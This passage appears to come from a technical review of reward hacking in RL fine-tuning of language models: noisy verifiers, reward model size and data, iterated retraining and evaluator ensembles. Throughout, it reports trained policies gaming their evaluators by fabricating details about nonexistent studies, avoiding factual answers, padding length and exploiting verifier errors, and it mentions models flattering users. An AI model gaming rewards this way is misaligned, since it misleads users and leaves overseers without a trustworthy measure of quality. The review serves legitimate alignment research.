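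*Rate or Fate?* analyzes this case for GRPO, a common RL algorithm. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation. The verifier passes right answers at one rate (the true-positive rate) and wrong answers at another (the false-positive rate). J is the first rate minus the second. A right answer's normalized score then exceeds a wrong one's by J/s on average, where s is the standard deviation of the verdicts. If p is the policy's share of wrong answers and η is the learning rate, p changes at the rate

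dp/dt = −η × (J/s) × p²(1 − p)².

Only J can be negative, so its sign determines whether wrong answers die out or take over. According to the paper, its size affects only how fast that happens.

In this model, a less noisy verifier changes how fast the policy learns, but not the levels of accuracy it passes through or their order. The paper's rule of thumb is that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps, but the slowdown grows as the policy becomes more accurate. With a verifier that passes 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones (J = 0.5), the equation implies that learning is twice as slow as with a perfect verifier when half the answers are wrong, three times as slow when 10% are wrong, and nearly nine times as slow when 1% are wrong.

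To test the theory, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly corrupted the test suite's verdicts. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, with no KL penalty. The model solved about 12.8% of held-out problems before training.

| J | Wrong answers passed | Right answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
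| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Accuracy barely moved at J = 0 but collapsed when J was negative, at −0.1. The collapse is surprisingly severe for a J so close to zero. The researchers suggest that failing policies wrote longer answers, which ran into the length limit and scored zero even when they were on the right track. This would have pushed the real J even lower.

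The two runs at J = 0.3 show that the mix of errors matters too. The verifier that never rejected right answers did worse. The paper relates this difference to its prediction for late training, but under that prediction errors should vanish faster with such a verifier. The equation's prediction for early training explains the result better. At the start, 87% of answers are wrong, and learning should be more than twice as fast when the verifier passes no wrong answers, because its verdicts vary less and GRPO's normalization magnifies the few passes. The advantage reverses only when most answers are right.

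The experiment supports the claim about learning speed better than the claim about final accuracy. Every noisy run ended below the clean one, so at a fixed budget, a developer with the noisier verifier gets a worse model. But accuracy was still rising in the runs with positive J when training stopped, and the researchers say they are agnostic about where the curves would end.

Adding a KL penalty also changes the result, because training then settles where the penalty's pull toward the reference policy balances the push from the reward. Suppose the reference policy is right half the time and the reward term's coefficient is ten times the penalty's. Under the paper's equation, a perfect verifier raises accuracy to about 93%, while the verifier that passes 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones raises it to only 82%. Either reducing the noise or weakening the penalty would raise the final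 accuracy here.

The most important limit concerns error rates that shift with the policy. J is an average over the wrong answers the policy currently writes, and the experiments held both error rates fixed. Real verifiers tend to pass some kinds of wrong answer much more often than others, and RL moves toward whatever passes most. In this invented example, hardening improves J and makes the outcome worse:

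| Pass rate | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 95% | 80% |
| Ordinary wrong answers | 30% | 5% |
| A rare exploit | 90% | 85% |

Hardening raises J from about 0.65 to 0.75, because the exploit is too rare to affect it. Before hardening, right answers passed more often than the exploit, so a policy trained for long enough would have favored right answers. The same policy would now end up producing the exploit, because it passes more often than right answers do. A stricter verifier needs checking for the right answers it now rejects as well as the wrong ones it still accepts.

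### How false positives cap selection

If the verifier's errors are repeatable, so that the same wrong answer passes every time, even a positive J doesn't lead to perfect accuracy. Take a developer who samples from the reference policy until something passes. The odds that the accepted answer is right are

final odds = starting odds × (true-positive rate / false-positive rate).

A policy that is right 20% of the time has odds of 1 to 4 of being right. A verifier that passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones multiplies those odds by 9, so 69% of the answers that pass are right. Drawing more samples raises the chance that at least one answer passes, but doesn't make a passing answer more likely to be right.

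Suppose a stricter verifier passes 60% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. J, the difference between these rates, falls from 0.80 to 0.55, so with random errors RL would learn more slowly but reach the same end. For selection, the ratio of the two rates rises from 9 to 12, which raises the cap from 69% to 75%. Selection also takes more sampling, about six draws per accepted answer instead of four. Whether the stricter verifier slows learning or raises the ceiling therefore depends on the kind of error, even when the average error rates are the same.

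The same distinction determines whether RL can exceed the cap. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with a fixed pass/fail verifier, the best policy under a KL penalty approaches the distribution of accepted samples as the penalty shrinks to zero, so in that limit its accuracy equals that of selection. With no penalty, any mix of passing answers earns full reward, whether or not those answers are correct.

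If a verifier gives graded scores, the developer can keep raising the passing mark. Dorner and colleagues describe this with the ROC curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible mark. As the mark rises, both rates shrink toward zero, and the ratio in the formula approaches the slope of the curve at its origin. That slope sets the limit on accuracy for both best-of-n and resampling. With starting accuracy of 20%, a slope of 9 again gives 69%, and a slope of 100 gives 96%. If some right answers score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 100%.

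The rest of the ROC curve affects how quickly accuracy reaches the limit, but not the limit itself. A developer could greatly improve a verifier's overall accuracy by fixing its errors on middling outputs without changing the best attainable result.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that when answers are simply right or wrong, best-of-n accuracy can decline only if the ROC curve is not concave, meaning that right answers are relatively rarer in some range of scores than in a lower range. The always-winning exploit is an extreme case because all the highest-scoring answers are wrong, so the curve's slope at the origin is zero and accuracy eventually falls to zero. If the curve is concave, accuracy may level off at a disappointing value, but drawing more samples never lowers it.

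Best-of-n accuracy at small n doesn't show what limit it will approach as n grows. At n = 2, it depends only on the starting accuracy and the area under the whole ROC curve, and curves with the same area can have very different slopes at the origin. Even very precise measurements up to some n generally leave both zero and 100% possible as the eventual limit. In tests on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy with few samples but clearly different accuracy with more.

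Programming benchmarks show this cap. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, let models resample until their code passed a benchmark's standard tests, then checked the accepted code with a much larger test suite. Some weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling, because too much of their passing code was wrong. When the researchers also subtracted a penalty for each wrong program accepted, reward rose and then fell, often peaking at fewer than ten samples. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a pass on a hard problem is more likely to be false. The standard tests' errors were the same with and without the penalty, so whether a curve declines can depend on how the gold standard scores a wrong answer relative to no answer. In mathematics, *Examining False Positives under Inference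 Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that a gap between automatic and manual accuracy persisted as the number of samples grew.

Stroebl's result is compatible with the finding in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) that stronger models' wrong outputs pass fixed checks more often. Stroebl's rate is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, while *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports the share of wrong answers that are accepted. Suppose every right answer passes. A weak model is right 20% of the time and 10% of its wrong answers pass, while a strong model is right 80% of the time and 30% of its wrong answers pass. The strong model's wrong answers are three times as likely to pass, but only 7% of its accepted answers are wrong, compared with 29% for the weak model. Because the share of wrong answers that pass can rise with model strength, a false-positive rate measured on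 one policy can't be carried over to a stronger one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* recommends measuring it again whenever the model changes.

Measuring a very low false-positive rate takes many labels. If a verifier rejects all of 1,000 wrong answers, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. If the policy gets a hard problem right 1% of the time and 90% of its right answers pass, the cap could then be anywhere between 75% and 100%. Labeling the outputs that the verifier scores highest is more efficient, because strong optimization will select those outputs.

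## What larger evaluators and more preference data change

The simplest ways to harden a reward model are to make it bigger and to train it on more comparisons. Neither targets a particular exploit, so either could reduce the exploitable errors that cause true reward to decline, or only the noise that slows its improvement. Published experiments show that both raise the peak of true reward, but they provide much less evidence about what happens after the peak.

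### A larger reward model

Gao and colleagues varied the reward model's size from 3 million to 3 billion parameters and kept the policy and the 90,000 training comparisons the same. They excluded two smaller models, which did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences.

Under RL, the same α fitted reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as the models grew. In the RL formula, α is the gold reward at d = 1, so size made almost no difference over the first nat of optimization. Larger reward models helped later, when their errors pull true reward down, and the researchers interpret the fall in β as a gain in robustness.

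The table shows what this implies for invented values of β, with α fixed at 0.5.

| β | Peak location d* | KL at the peak (nats) | Ceiling H | KL where the whole gain is lost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4.5 | 20 | 0.90 | 148 |
| 0.15 | 10.3 | 106 | 1.55 | 786 |
| 0.10 | 54.6 | 2,981 | 5.46 | 22,026 |

Lowering β from 0.20 to 0.15 moves the peak to 2.3 times the d and makes it 1.7 times as high. The larger evaluator therefore both delays the peak and raises it. A pure delay would have left the peak at 0.90 and lowered gold reward at d = 1. At 20 nats, where the β = 0.20 curve peaks, the β = 0.15 curve has already reached 1.23.

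The last row shows the risk of extrapolating. Gao et al. scaled gold reward to a standard deviation of 1, so the row implies an average gain of 5.46 standard deviations after nearly 3,000 nats, which is hard to believe. Even moderate errors in β matter. If the true value were 0.165 instead of 0.15, the peak would be 1.26 instead of 1.55 and would come at 58 nats instead of 106.

In this formula, a larger evaluator never removes the decline, but this is partly an assumption because the formula can't represent any other kind of tail.

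With best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with size, and β again fell.

### More comparisons

For RL, Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data with a 12-million-parameter reward model. For best-of-n, they tried every combination of reward model size and amount of data. More data gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization, but α and β changed less regularly with data than with reward model size.

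With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A model that guesses has a validation loss of ln 2, or 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only to 0.686, while training on 8,000 reduced it to 0.655. Larger reward models needed about as much data as smaller ones before they clearly beat chance, but then generally improved faster. The researchers warn that this last result contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be peculiar to this setup.

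Reward model size and the amount of preference data may be partly interchangeable. Gao et al. hypothesized that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, regardless of how they reached that loss, and found weak support for this at n = 1,000.

A more recent experiment supports part of the hypothesis. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained one proxy from a Qwen model and another from a Llama model. The Qwen proxy learned faster, so they gave it only 3,000 comparisons and the Llama proxy 20,000, which brought both to 79.8% accuracy on held-out preferences. They then ran RL against each proxy and measured the share of the rise in proxy score that had no matching rise in gold reward. For a Qwen policy, this share was 41% with the Qwen proxy and 43% with the Llama proxy. For a Llama policy, it was 61% with the Qwen proxy and 66%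 with the Llama proxy.

So equally accurate evaluators allowed similar amounts of exploitation, and the choice of policy mattered more. The exploits were very different, though. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy made up details about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97% to 100% of probes. Policies trained against the Llama proxy mostly stopped answering factual questions and explained how to look up the answer instead. A developer who knows only an evaluator's accuracy may be able to guess how much of the proxy gain will be false, but not what harm will come with it.

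### A bound on what the data can support

Aouad and colleagues set out to find the law for data that Gao's sweep had left unclear. In their model, gold rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and any given response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Whoever collects the M comparisons chooses the pairs without knowing the rewards or the prompts to come. A policy within K nats of the reference policy can then gain at most

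σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof treats the two limits separately. The first uses a general inequality: the average of any quantity f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the reference policy. Let f be t times a response's gold reward above the mean, for some positive t. Because the rewards are normal and the reference policy chooses without knowing them, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

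gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2,

and the best choice of t turns the right-hand side into σ√(2K).

The second limit comes from the number of responses compared, which is at most 2M for M comparisons. The labels give no information about other responses, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At most about 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt. Even a policy that always found the best of them would gain no more than the expected maximum of that many normal draws, which is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

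The researchers also show that a policy can get close to this bound. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair to get a complete ranking. The policy draws a random subset of about e^K relevant responses and picks the highest-ranked one. For large budgets, its gain is within a factor of √2 of the bound. Random errors in the labels don't change this result if there are enough comparisons. In practice, the KL budget should grow with ln(pM), because a larger budget takes the policy further than the data can support.

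### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues tested the law by training proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recording the highest gold reward each reached under best-of-n. With the smallest proxy (0.6 billion parameters) and error-free labels, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak height, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M.

These results are good evidence that more data raises the peak of true reward. A pure delay would only stretch the curve along the distance axis, which can't raise its highest point over a fixed range of distances, so it couldn't have produced successively higher peaks on the same grid.

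The evidence for the exact law, a line in √(ln M), is weaker. A line in ln M fitted almost as well, and it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better (95.4% against 95.1%) when the researchers added realistic noise that changed a third of the labels. The two lines are hard to tell apart over this range because, if they agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most 4% of the total rise. At 30 million comparisons, the line in ln M would predict a further rise 74% as large as the one measured so far, and the line in √(ln M) would predict one 59% as large.

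The grid of sample sizes could also have influenced the choice. It stops at n = 8,192, or 8.0 nats. If a well-trained proxy's curve is still rising there, the recorded peak is too low, which would make growth appear to slow at large M and favor the square root. The square root did significantly better than ln M for the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter proxies, which should peak later, but not for the smallest. A cut-off grid would produce this pattern, but we would also see it if the theory were right.

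In this experiment, larger datasets also meant more prompts and more updates of the reward model. Every dataset had 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Because that ratio was fixed, the experiment can't separate the value of another comparison from the value of another prompt. Each update used 600 comparisons and training made a single pass, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest allowed 500. Gao's test with repeated passes suggests that more updates alone help little, but that may not hold in a case as extreme as a single update.

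A bigger gap between the theory and the experiment concerns generalization. The theory assumes that comparisons teach the evaluator nothing about responses that were not compared, but in the experiment the proxies scored only new responses to new prompts, so all of their success came from generalizing. The researchers describe p as a stylized measure of generalization, but they didn't measure it. If p were 1, the KL limit would already be the smaller of the two limits at about 1,500 comparisons, and further data couldn't have raised the bound on this grid. For data to remain the limit up to 300,000 comparisons, p would have to be below about 0.5%. The good fit therefore supports the formula more than it supports the explanation for it.

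### Whether the curve flattens or falls

Aouad's bound levels off at large K, but it covers only the best policy within a budget, so it doesn't show what a trained policy will do. Wang and colleagues did see a plateau in real training. In one run, gold reward peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat while the proxy score kept climbing, so the optimizer hadn't simply stalled. The share of the proxy gain without a matching gain in gold reward rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end.

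They attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. With a weaker penalty, gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 under two stronger penalties. But in the main runs, which used an intermediate penalty, the fall ranged from 0 to 0.10, so one run at 0.067 is weak evidence for this explanation. A longer run without the penalty would be a better test of whether these evaluators produce a decline like Gao's.

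### Retraining the evaluator in rounds

A developer can also collect new comparisons during optimization, on outputs the policy has started to produce. In Gao's calculation, k equal rounds give a total gold reward of k × G(d/k), which multiplies both the ceiling and the peak distance by k. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, four rounds would raise the ceiling from 0.90 to about 3.6. At a given total distance, retraining adds βd ln k, so it helps most when the evaluator has large exploitable errors. It does not reduce the noise that lowers α.

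This prediction is far more optimistic than Aouad's bound. If four rounds mean 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, the data limit rises by only 9% when p is 1 and by 24% when p is 0.5%. The bound doesn't cover retraining, because it assumes nobody uses earlier results to choose later comparisons. But Gao's 300% holds only if α and β stay the same in every round.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF. Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million and most of the proxy reward models 70 million. In each round, the latest policy wrote responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled a pair of responses for each instruction. The researchers then trained a new proxy and ran PPO against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated nearly every version of the experiment with eight random seeds.

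The best version pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from the reference policy each round. Gold reward at a given KL divergence improved with every round, but by less each time, and most methods gained little after the third. Gold reward fell below zero beyond a KL of about 200 in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth, although some overoptimization remained in every version. Each reward model was most accurate near the outputs it had been trained on, and its scores drifted from the gold model's as the policy moved away from those outputs.

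Pooling also increased the training data from 1,000 comparisons for the first reward model to 4,000 for the fourth, which crosses the threshold that Gao et al. found. Wolf and colleagues also trained each reward model on only the newest 1,000 comparisons. Gold reward was still much better than in the first round, especially at high KL, and pooling improved it further. Fresh comparisons therefore help even when their number doesn't grow.

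Restarting from the reference policy doesn't match Gao's calculation, in which each round continues from the previous policy and the distances add up. Wolf and colleagues also tried continuing from the previous policy, and it performed worst. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth.

This result doesn't quite refute the formula, which predicts a higher ceiling only if each round stops near its own peak. If every round runs to 2.7 times its peak distance, k × G(d/k) is zero for any k, and beyond that each round is a net loss. Wolf's rounds had a fixed length and went well past the peak. The policy's outputs had also become less varied, so later rounds had a narrower range of outputs to learn from, an effect the formula leaves out. A fair test would stop each round at its peak in gold reward before collecting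 new comparisons.

### When retraining makes the evaluator worse

The assumption of constant coefficients can also fail in the other direction. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyzes a loop in which the policy's outputs determine the evaluator's next training set. It shows that the true effect of changing the policy has two parts: the change in proxy score under the current evaluator, and the effect of the new outputs on the evaluator's future parameters. Ordinary RL ignores the second part.

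A policy that took the second part into account would avoid outputs that the evaluator currently overrates, since feedback on them would soon lower their scores. Otherwise the policy favors those outputs, and Gauthier and colleagues argue that retraining the evaluator on them can then reinforce its errors instead of correcting them. In their experiments with small networks, this was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality. The effects of size and retraining may therefore depend on each other, with a larger evaluator improving more from the same new comparisons. They propose an extra penalty on the policy rather than a change to the evaluator.

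Wolf's results showed no such collapse when the researchers pooled the data and restarted the policy. Old comparisons presumably keep the evaluator accurate on outputs the current policy no longer produces.

### Updating the evaluator continuously

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared update schedules using a 9-billion-parameter policy. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the preferences and evaluated the results. One method trained the reward model once, on the reference policy's responses. Another retrained it after every 25,600 comparisons, pooling the data and restarting the policy as in Wolf's best version. A third updated both models after every 64 comparisons.

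Periodic retraining and continuous updating both gave much higher win rates than training once on the same number of comparisons. The researchers kept the checkpoint with the best win rate for training once and for periodic retraining, so comparing those two methods nearly amounts to comparing their peak win rates. The best method combined continuous updating with labeling the pairs where its uncertainty was highest. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched the win rate from training once on 200,000. The researchers project that a million comparisons with this method would match a billion with training once, but this requires extrapolating the curve for training once from 200,000 comparisons.

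Frequently updating the evaluator didn't prevent a collapse on its own. With earlier versions of continuous updating, the win rate fell sharply after a certain number of batches. A lower learning rate postponed the fall but reduced performance. Adding a small positive constant to every reward signal, a change to the optimizer, did prevent the collapse. Win rates alone can't show whether the original collapse came from overoptimization or unstable training.

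Some methods update the evaluator without new labels. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave the reward model access to the policy's internal activations and adjusted its final layers at every training step, treating the responses it scored highest and lowest as the preferred and rejected ones. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, the win rate on a standard chat benchmark rose from 30.2% to 38.2%. Updating the final layer without the activations raised it only to 31.8%. The improved policy had also moved further from the reference policy, and a comparison of finished policies can't show whether either one had passed its peak. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cautions that self-generated rewards alone often fail to produce a reliable evaluator. It also warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each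 other may settle on a form of exploitation that is harder to see.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the longest published series of rounds, 15 generations of Meta's social chat models, with reward models retrained on new annotations and user data. The team kept each step small to avoid overfitting. Of the eight models that Meta deployed after the public launch, seven increased engagement in week-long randomized trials with real users. That is more rounds of improvement than Wolf's plateau after three would suggest, and the measured gains didn't depend on a learned gold model that could have inflated them. But every generation also brought new training data for the policy itself, and no parallel series kept the old reward model, so the trials don't isolate the effect of retraining the evaluator. Engagement is also a questionable gold standard, since people may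 spend more time with a model that flatters them.

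## What ensembles and weight averaging change

A developer can also train several reward models and combine them, hoping that when one overrates an output, the others won't. If the models all start from the same pretrained model, this takes much less compute than pretraining a larger evaluator. The more errors the models share, the less this helps, because no way of combining them removes an error they all make.

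### Rules for combining reward models

The mean rule gives each output the average of the members' scores, and the worst-case rule gives it the lowest. The variance-penalized rule reduces an output's reward when the members' scores differ, by subtracting λ times the variance of the scores from their mean, where λ is a constant that the developer chooses.

Suppose five models score response A at 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 3.0, and all five score response B at 1.3. The mean rule ranks A higher, at 1.40 to 1.30, because of a single high score. The worst-case rule gives A 0.90, and the variance-penalized rule with λ = 0.5 gives it 1.08, so both rank B higher. If all five models had scored A at 3.0, all three rules would have ranked A higher.

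The two cautious rules, unlike the mean rule, need the models' scores to share a zero point on each prompt. Otherwise the lowest of five scores may come from the model with the lowest zero point. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

Weight averaging combines the parameters of several reward models instead of their scores. The developer fine-tunes the models from one pretrained model and averages each parameter across them. The resulting model takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals.

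### Shared and individual errors

A member's error on an output has two parts: c, which every member shares, and u, which belongs to that member alone. If the parts are independent and u has the same variance for every member, the mean of k members has an error variance of

Var(c) + Var(u)/k.

Adding members shrinks only the second term. Suppose true reward has a variance of 1, each part of the error has a variance of 0.5, and everything is normally distributed. With one model, an ideal optimizer gains 1.00 standard deviations of true reward per unit of d. With five models it gains 1.12, and adding more cannot raise the gain above 1.15.

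Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the same limit as an effective number of evaluators. If any two members' errors have correlation ρ, k members reduce the error variance as much as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones would. In their tests, four evaluators were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a ρ of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of members would be equivalent to only 1.8. The true effective number may be somewhat higher, because they measured errors against another learned model, and that model's random errors are indistinguishable from errors shared by the whole panel.

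Comparing the members' scores can't reveal the error they share. If every member scores a response one point too high, the scores are the same as for a response that really is one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. A variance penalty therefore acts only on individual errors, and low disagreement is no evidence that an output is good. The shared error can be large. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions, and the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

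Afrin and Shihab also bound how much best-of-n can exploit an ensemble. If v is the error variance of the mean score and the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the score overrates the chosen response by at most √(2v ln n) on average, apart from any constant offset. In the example above, five members cut v from 1.0 to 0.6, so the ensemble's bound at n of about 2,150 equals a single model's at n = 100. This slows the growth of the error without slowing the growth of the real gain, so the effect isn't purely a delay.

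In their test on real models, averaging evaluators gave a modest benefit. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school math problems, and five evaluators chose among them. The mean of all five picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with about 7.2% for the average single evaluator. A perfect evaluator would have reached 36.7%. No other way of combining the evaluators clearly beat the plain mean. Because the test ended at n = 32, it cannot show whether averaging raises the peak of true reward or only delays its decline.

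### Individual and shared exploits

Similar arithmetic applies to exploits. In the earlier model, one output in 1,000 is an exploit that always wins. If nine-tenths of each member's exploits fool only that member and the rest fool every member, only the shared exploits work under the worst-case rule. The ensemble then has the same effect as making exploits ten times rarer. True reward peaks higher and later, then collapses in the same way.

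The mean rule can do better or worse than a single model here, depending on how much an exploit inflates a score. With five members, an exploit that adds 10 standard deviations to one score adds only 2 to the mean, which makes it nearly harmless. An exploit that adds 50 raises the mean by 10, which is still enough for the output to score highest. With exploits that large, the policy can use the individual exploits of all five members, so about 4.6 outputs in 1,000 are exploits, and the peak drops from about 2.3 to about 1.8.

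### An early success

Coste and colleagues published the first systematic test of ensembles against overoptimization in language models. They trained five reward models of 44 million parameters on the same data, changing only the random seed for the output layer and the order of the examples. The gold standard was a 7-billion-parameter reward model. In half the experiments, they flipped 25% of its preference labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

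Under best-of-n, the ensembles' gold reward at n = 12,500 (8.4 nats) was about 30% higher than the single models' average with clean labels, and about 75% higher with noisy ones. The larger gain with noisy labels is consistent with ensembles averaging out individual errors but not shared ones. The members' scores differed much more from the start when the labels were noisy, which suggests that their individual errors were larger.

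These percentages compare the ends of the curves, not the peaks. With noisy labels, some single models had already declined by n = 12,500, so part of the 75% comes from avoiding that decline. The percentages also depend on where zero falls on the gold scale. In the noisy case, the ensembles' choices beat the single models' choices in only about 58% of prompt-by-prompt comparisons.

The result with clean labels is better evidence about whether ensembles raise the peak. Coste and colleagues found it hard to produce any decline under best-of-n without label noise, so the single models were probably at or before their peaks when the ensembles led by 30%. If the ensembles had only delayed the decline, they would have been behind at that point. The results support higher gold reward within the tested range, though the single models might have caught up with more samples. The curves don't show whether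 gold reward would eventually decline under the worst-case and variance-penalized rules, because neither curve had peaked by n = 12,500. Gold reward did decline under the mean rule with noisy labels.

Over 3,000 steps of PPO, the two cautious rules removed the decline only when combined with a KL penalty. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough and didn't visibly lower gold reward, whereas a single model needed 0.2, which did lower it. Averaging narrows the spread of the scores, so the same coefficient restrains the policy more, but this effect is too small to explain a twentyfold difference. If the members' scores have a correlation of 0.6, the mean of five has 82% of one model's spread, which makes the penalty only about 1.2 times as strong.

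In a run of 10,000 steps with noisy labels and the 0.01 penalty, gold reward under the ensembles stayed close to its best level. Coste and colleagues conclude that ensembles remove the need for early stopping. That holds for the late part of training in this setup, with this penalty and number of steps. The result would be stronger if the policy's KL divergence had kept growing throughout, because that would rule out a stalled policy.

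The speed of optimization affects the comparison of evaluator sizes. Runs against the 1.3-billion-parameter evaluators were slower and lasted 6,000 steps. The ensembles' advantage over single models became clearer in the later steps, at higher KL, so stopping at 3,000 steps would have understated it. When an evaluator slows the policy, stopping early can therefore hide a real benefit as well as suggest one that doesn't exist.

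Adding a fourth ensemble member noticeably improved final gold reward, but adding a fifth usually helped little. The formula for error variance predicts that the fifth member would help 60% as much as the fourth. The measured pattern may be partly due to chance, since most of the PPO comparisons used one seed.

### Different pretraining seeds

The reward models in Coste's ensembles all started from the same pretrained model, so they could have inherited the same errors from it. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by taking their 25 reward models for each task and model size and building two kinds of five-member ensemble. In one kind, the members differed in pretraining seed. In the other, they shared a pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning seed.

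Ensemble members with different pretraining make more varied choices. When two 220-million-parameter reward models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked the same one 70% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 45% if they didn't.

In best-of-n, the researchers went up to n = 64 for summaries of Reddit posts and n = 32 for dialogue, which is too short a range to show a peak. At n = 64 with 3-billion-parameter evaluators, the chosen summary beat one from the reference policy 85.3% of the time with a single evaluator, 87.3% with an ensemble of fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% with an ensemble of pretraining seeds. The ensemble figures use the mean rule, which was usually the best or close to it. The worst-case rule generally did worse, unlike in Coste's noisy experiments. PaLM-2-Large, the second gold standard, also rated ensembles above single models on both tasks.

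RL does show one. The table gives gold reward after RL on the dialogue task with 220-million-parameter evaluators. The ensembles use the mean rule. A weaker KL penalty lets the policy move further.

| KL penalty | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

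The ensemble with different pretraining seeds reaches a highest gold reward 0.32 above the single model's, at a weaker penalty. Gold reward then declines, so this ensemble raises the peak but still overoptimizes. With different fine-tuning seeds, the peak barely rises and mostly comes later, which is much closer to a pure delay. The true peaks may lie between the penalties tested, but that probably doesn't explain a gap as large as 0.32.

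The results for larger evaluators are less complete. On the summarization task with 770-million-parameter evaluators, gold reward under a single model peaked at 1.51 and then fell. Under the ensemble of pretraining seeds, it reached 2.04 at the weakest penalty and was still rising, so the peak is higher, but whether gold reward would later fall is unknown. With 3-billion-parameter evaluators, gold reward was still rising under both the single model and the ensemble, so neither peak can be located.

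The gold model that produced these scores was trained on the same preference data as the evaluators, but the ensembles still had an advantage when PaLM-2-Large judged the policies instead.

In the same data, a single larger model did slightly better on the dialogue task than an ensemble of five smaller ones, with fewer parameters in total. A single model of 770 million parameters reached 1.83, compared with 1.75 for five models of 220 million. A single model of 3 billion reached 2.32, compared with 2.29 for five models of 770 million. However, the gold model came from the same family as the evaluators and may favor larger members of it. An ensemble of pretraining seeds also needs a separate pretraining run for each member, which removes the main compute advantage of ensembles.

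### Exploits that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific exploits in the policies' outputs and found several that the ensemble of pretraining seeds didn't prevent. In the dialogue preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After RL against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. When the evaluators scored factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which left fewer claims to get wrong. Policies trained against individual ensemble members mostly changed in the same ways.

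The researchers' explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for outputs near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it far from the training data. RL moves the policy into regions where all the ensemble members extrapolate in the same direction. For instance, human annotators slightly preferred longer summaries, and every reward model extended that preference to lengths that no annotator had judged.

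Coste's measurements of disagreement fit this account. With noisy labels and scores averaged across the ensemble, the variance between members' scores grew about 2.5 times during PPO, as the policy moved toward outputs that some members overrated. With a variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. The penalty kept the policy away from errors specific to individual members, but a policy exploiting an error the members shared would show the same low variance.

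### Cheaper ensembles

Running five reward models on every output takes a lot of compute, so several researchers have tried to get the benefit of an ensemble from one model. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter network with three output layers, or heads, and used the lowest of the three scores. They ran PPO for 15 epochs and scored the results with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Gold reward rose and then fell when the policy was trained against a single-headed reward model. The policy trained against the three-headed model overoptimized less, and its gold reward was similar to that of a policy trained against three separate models.

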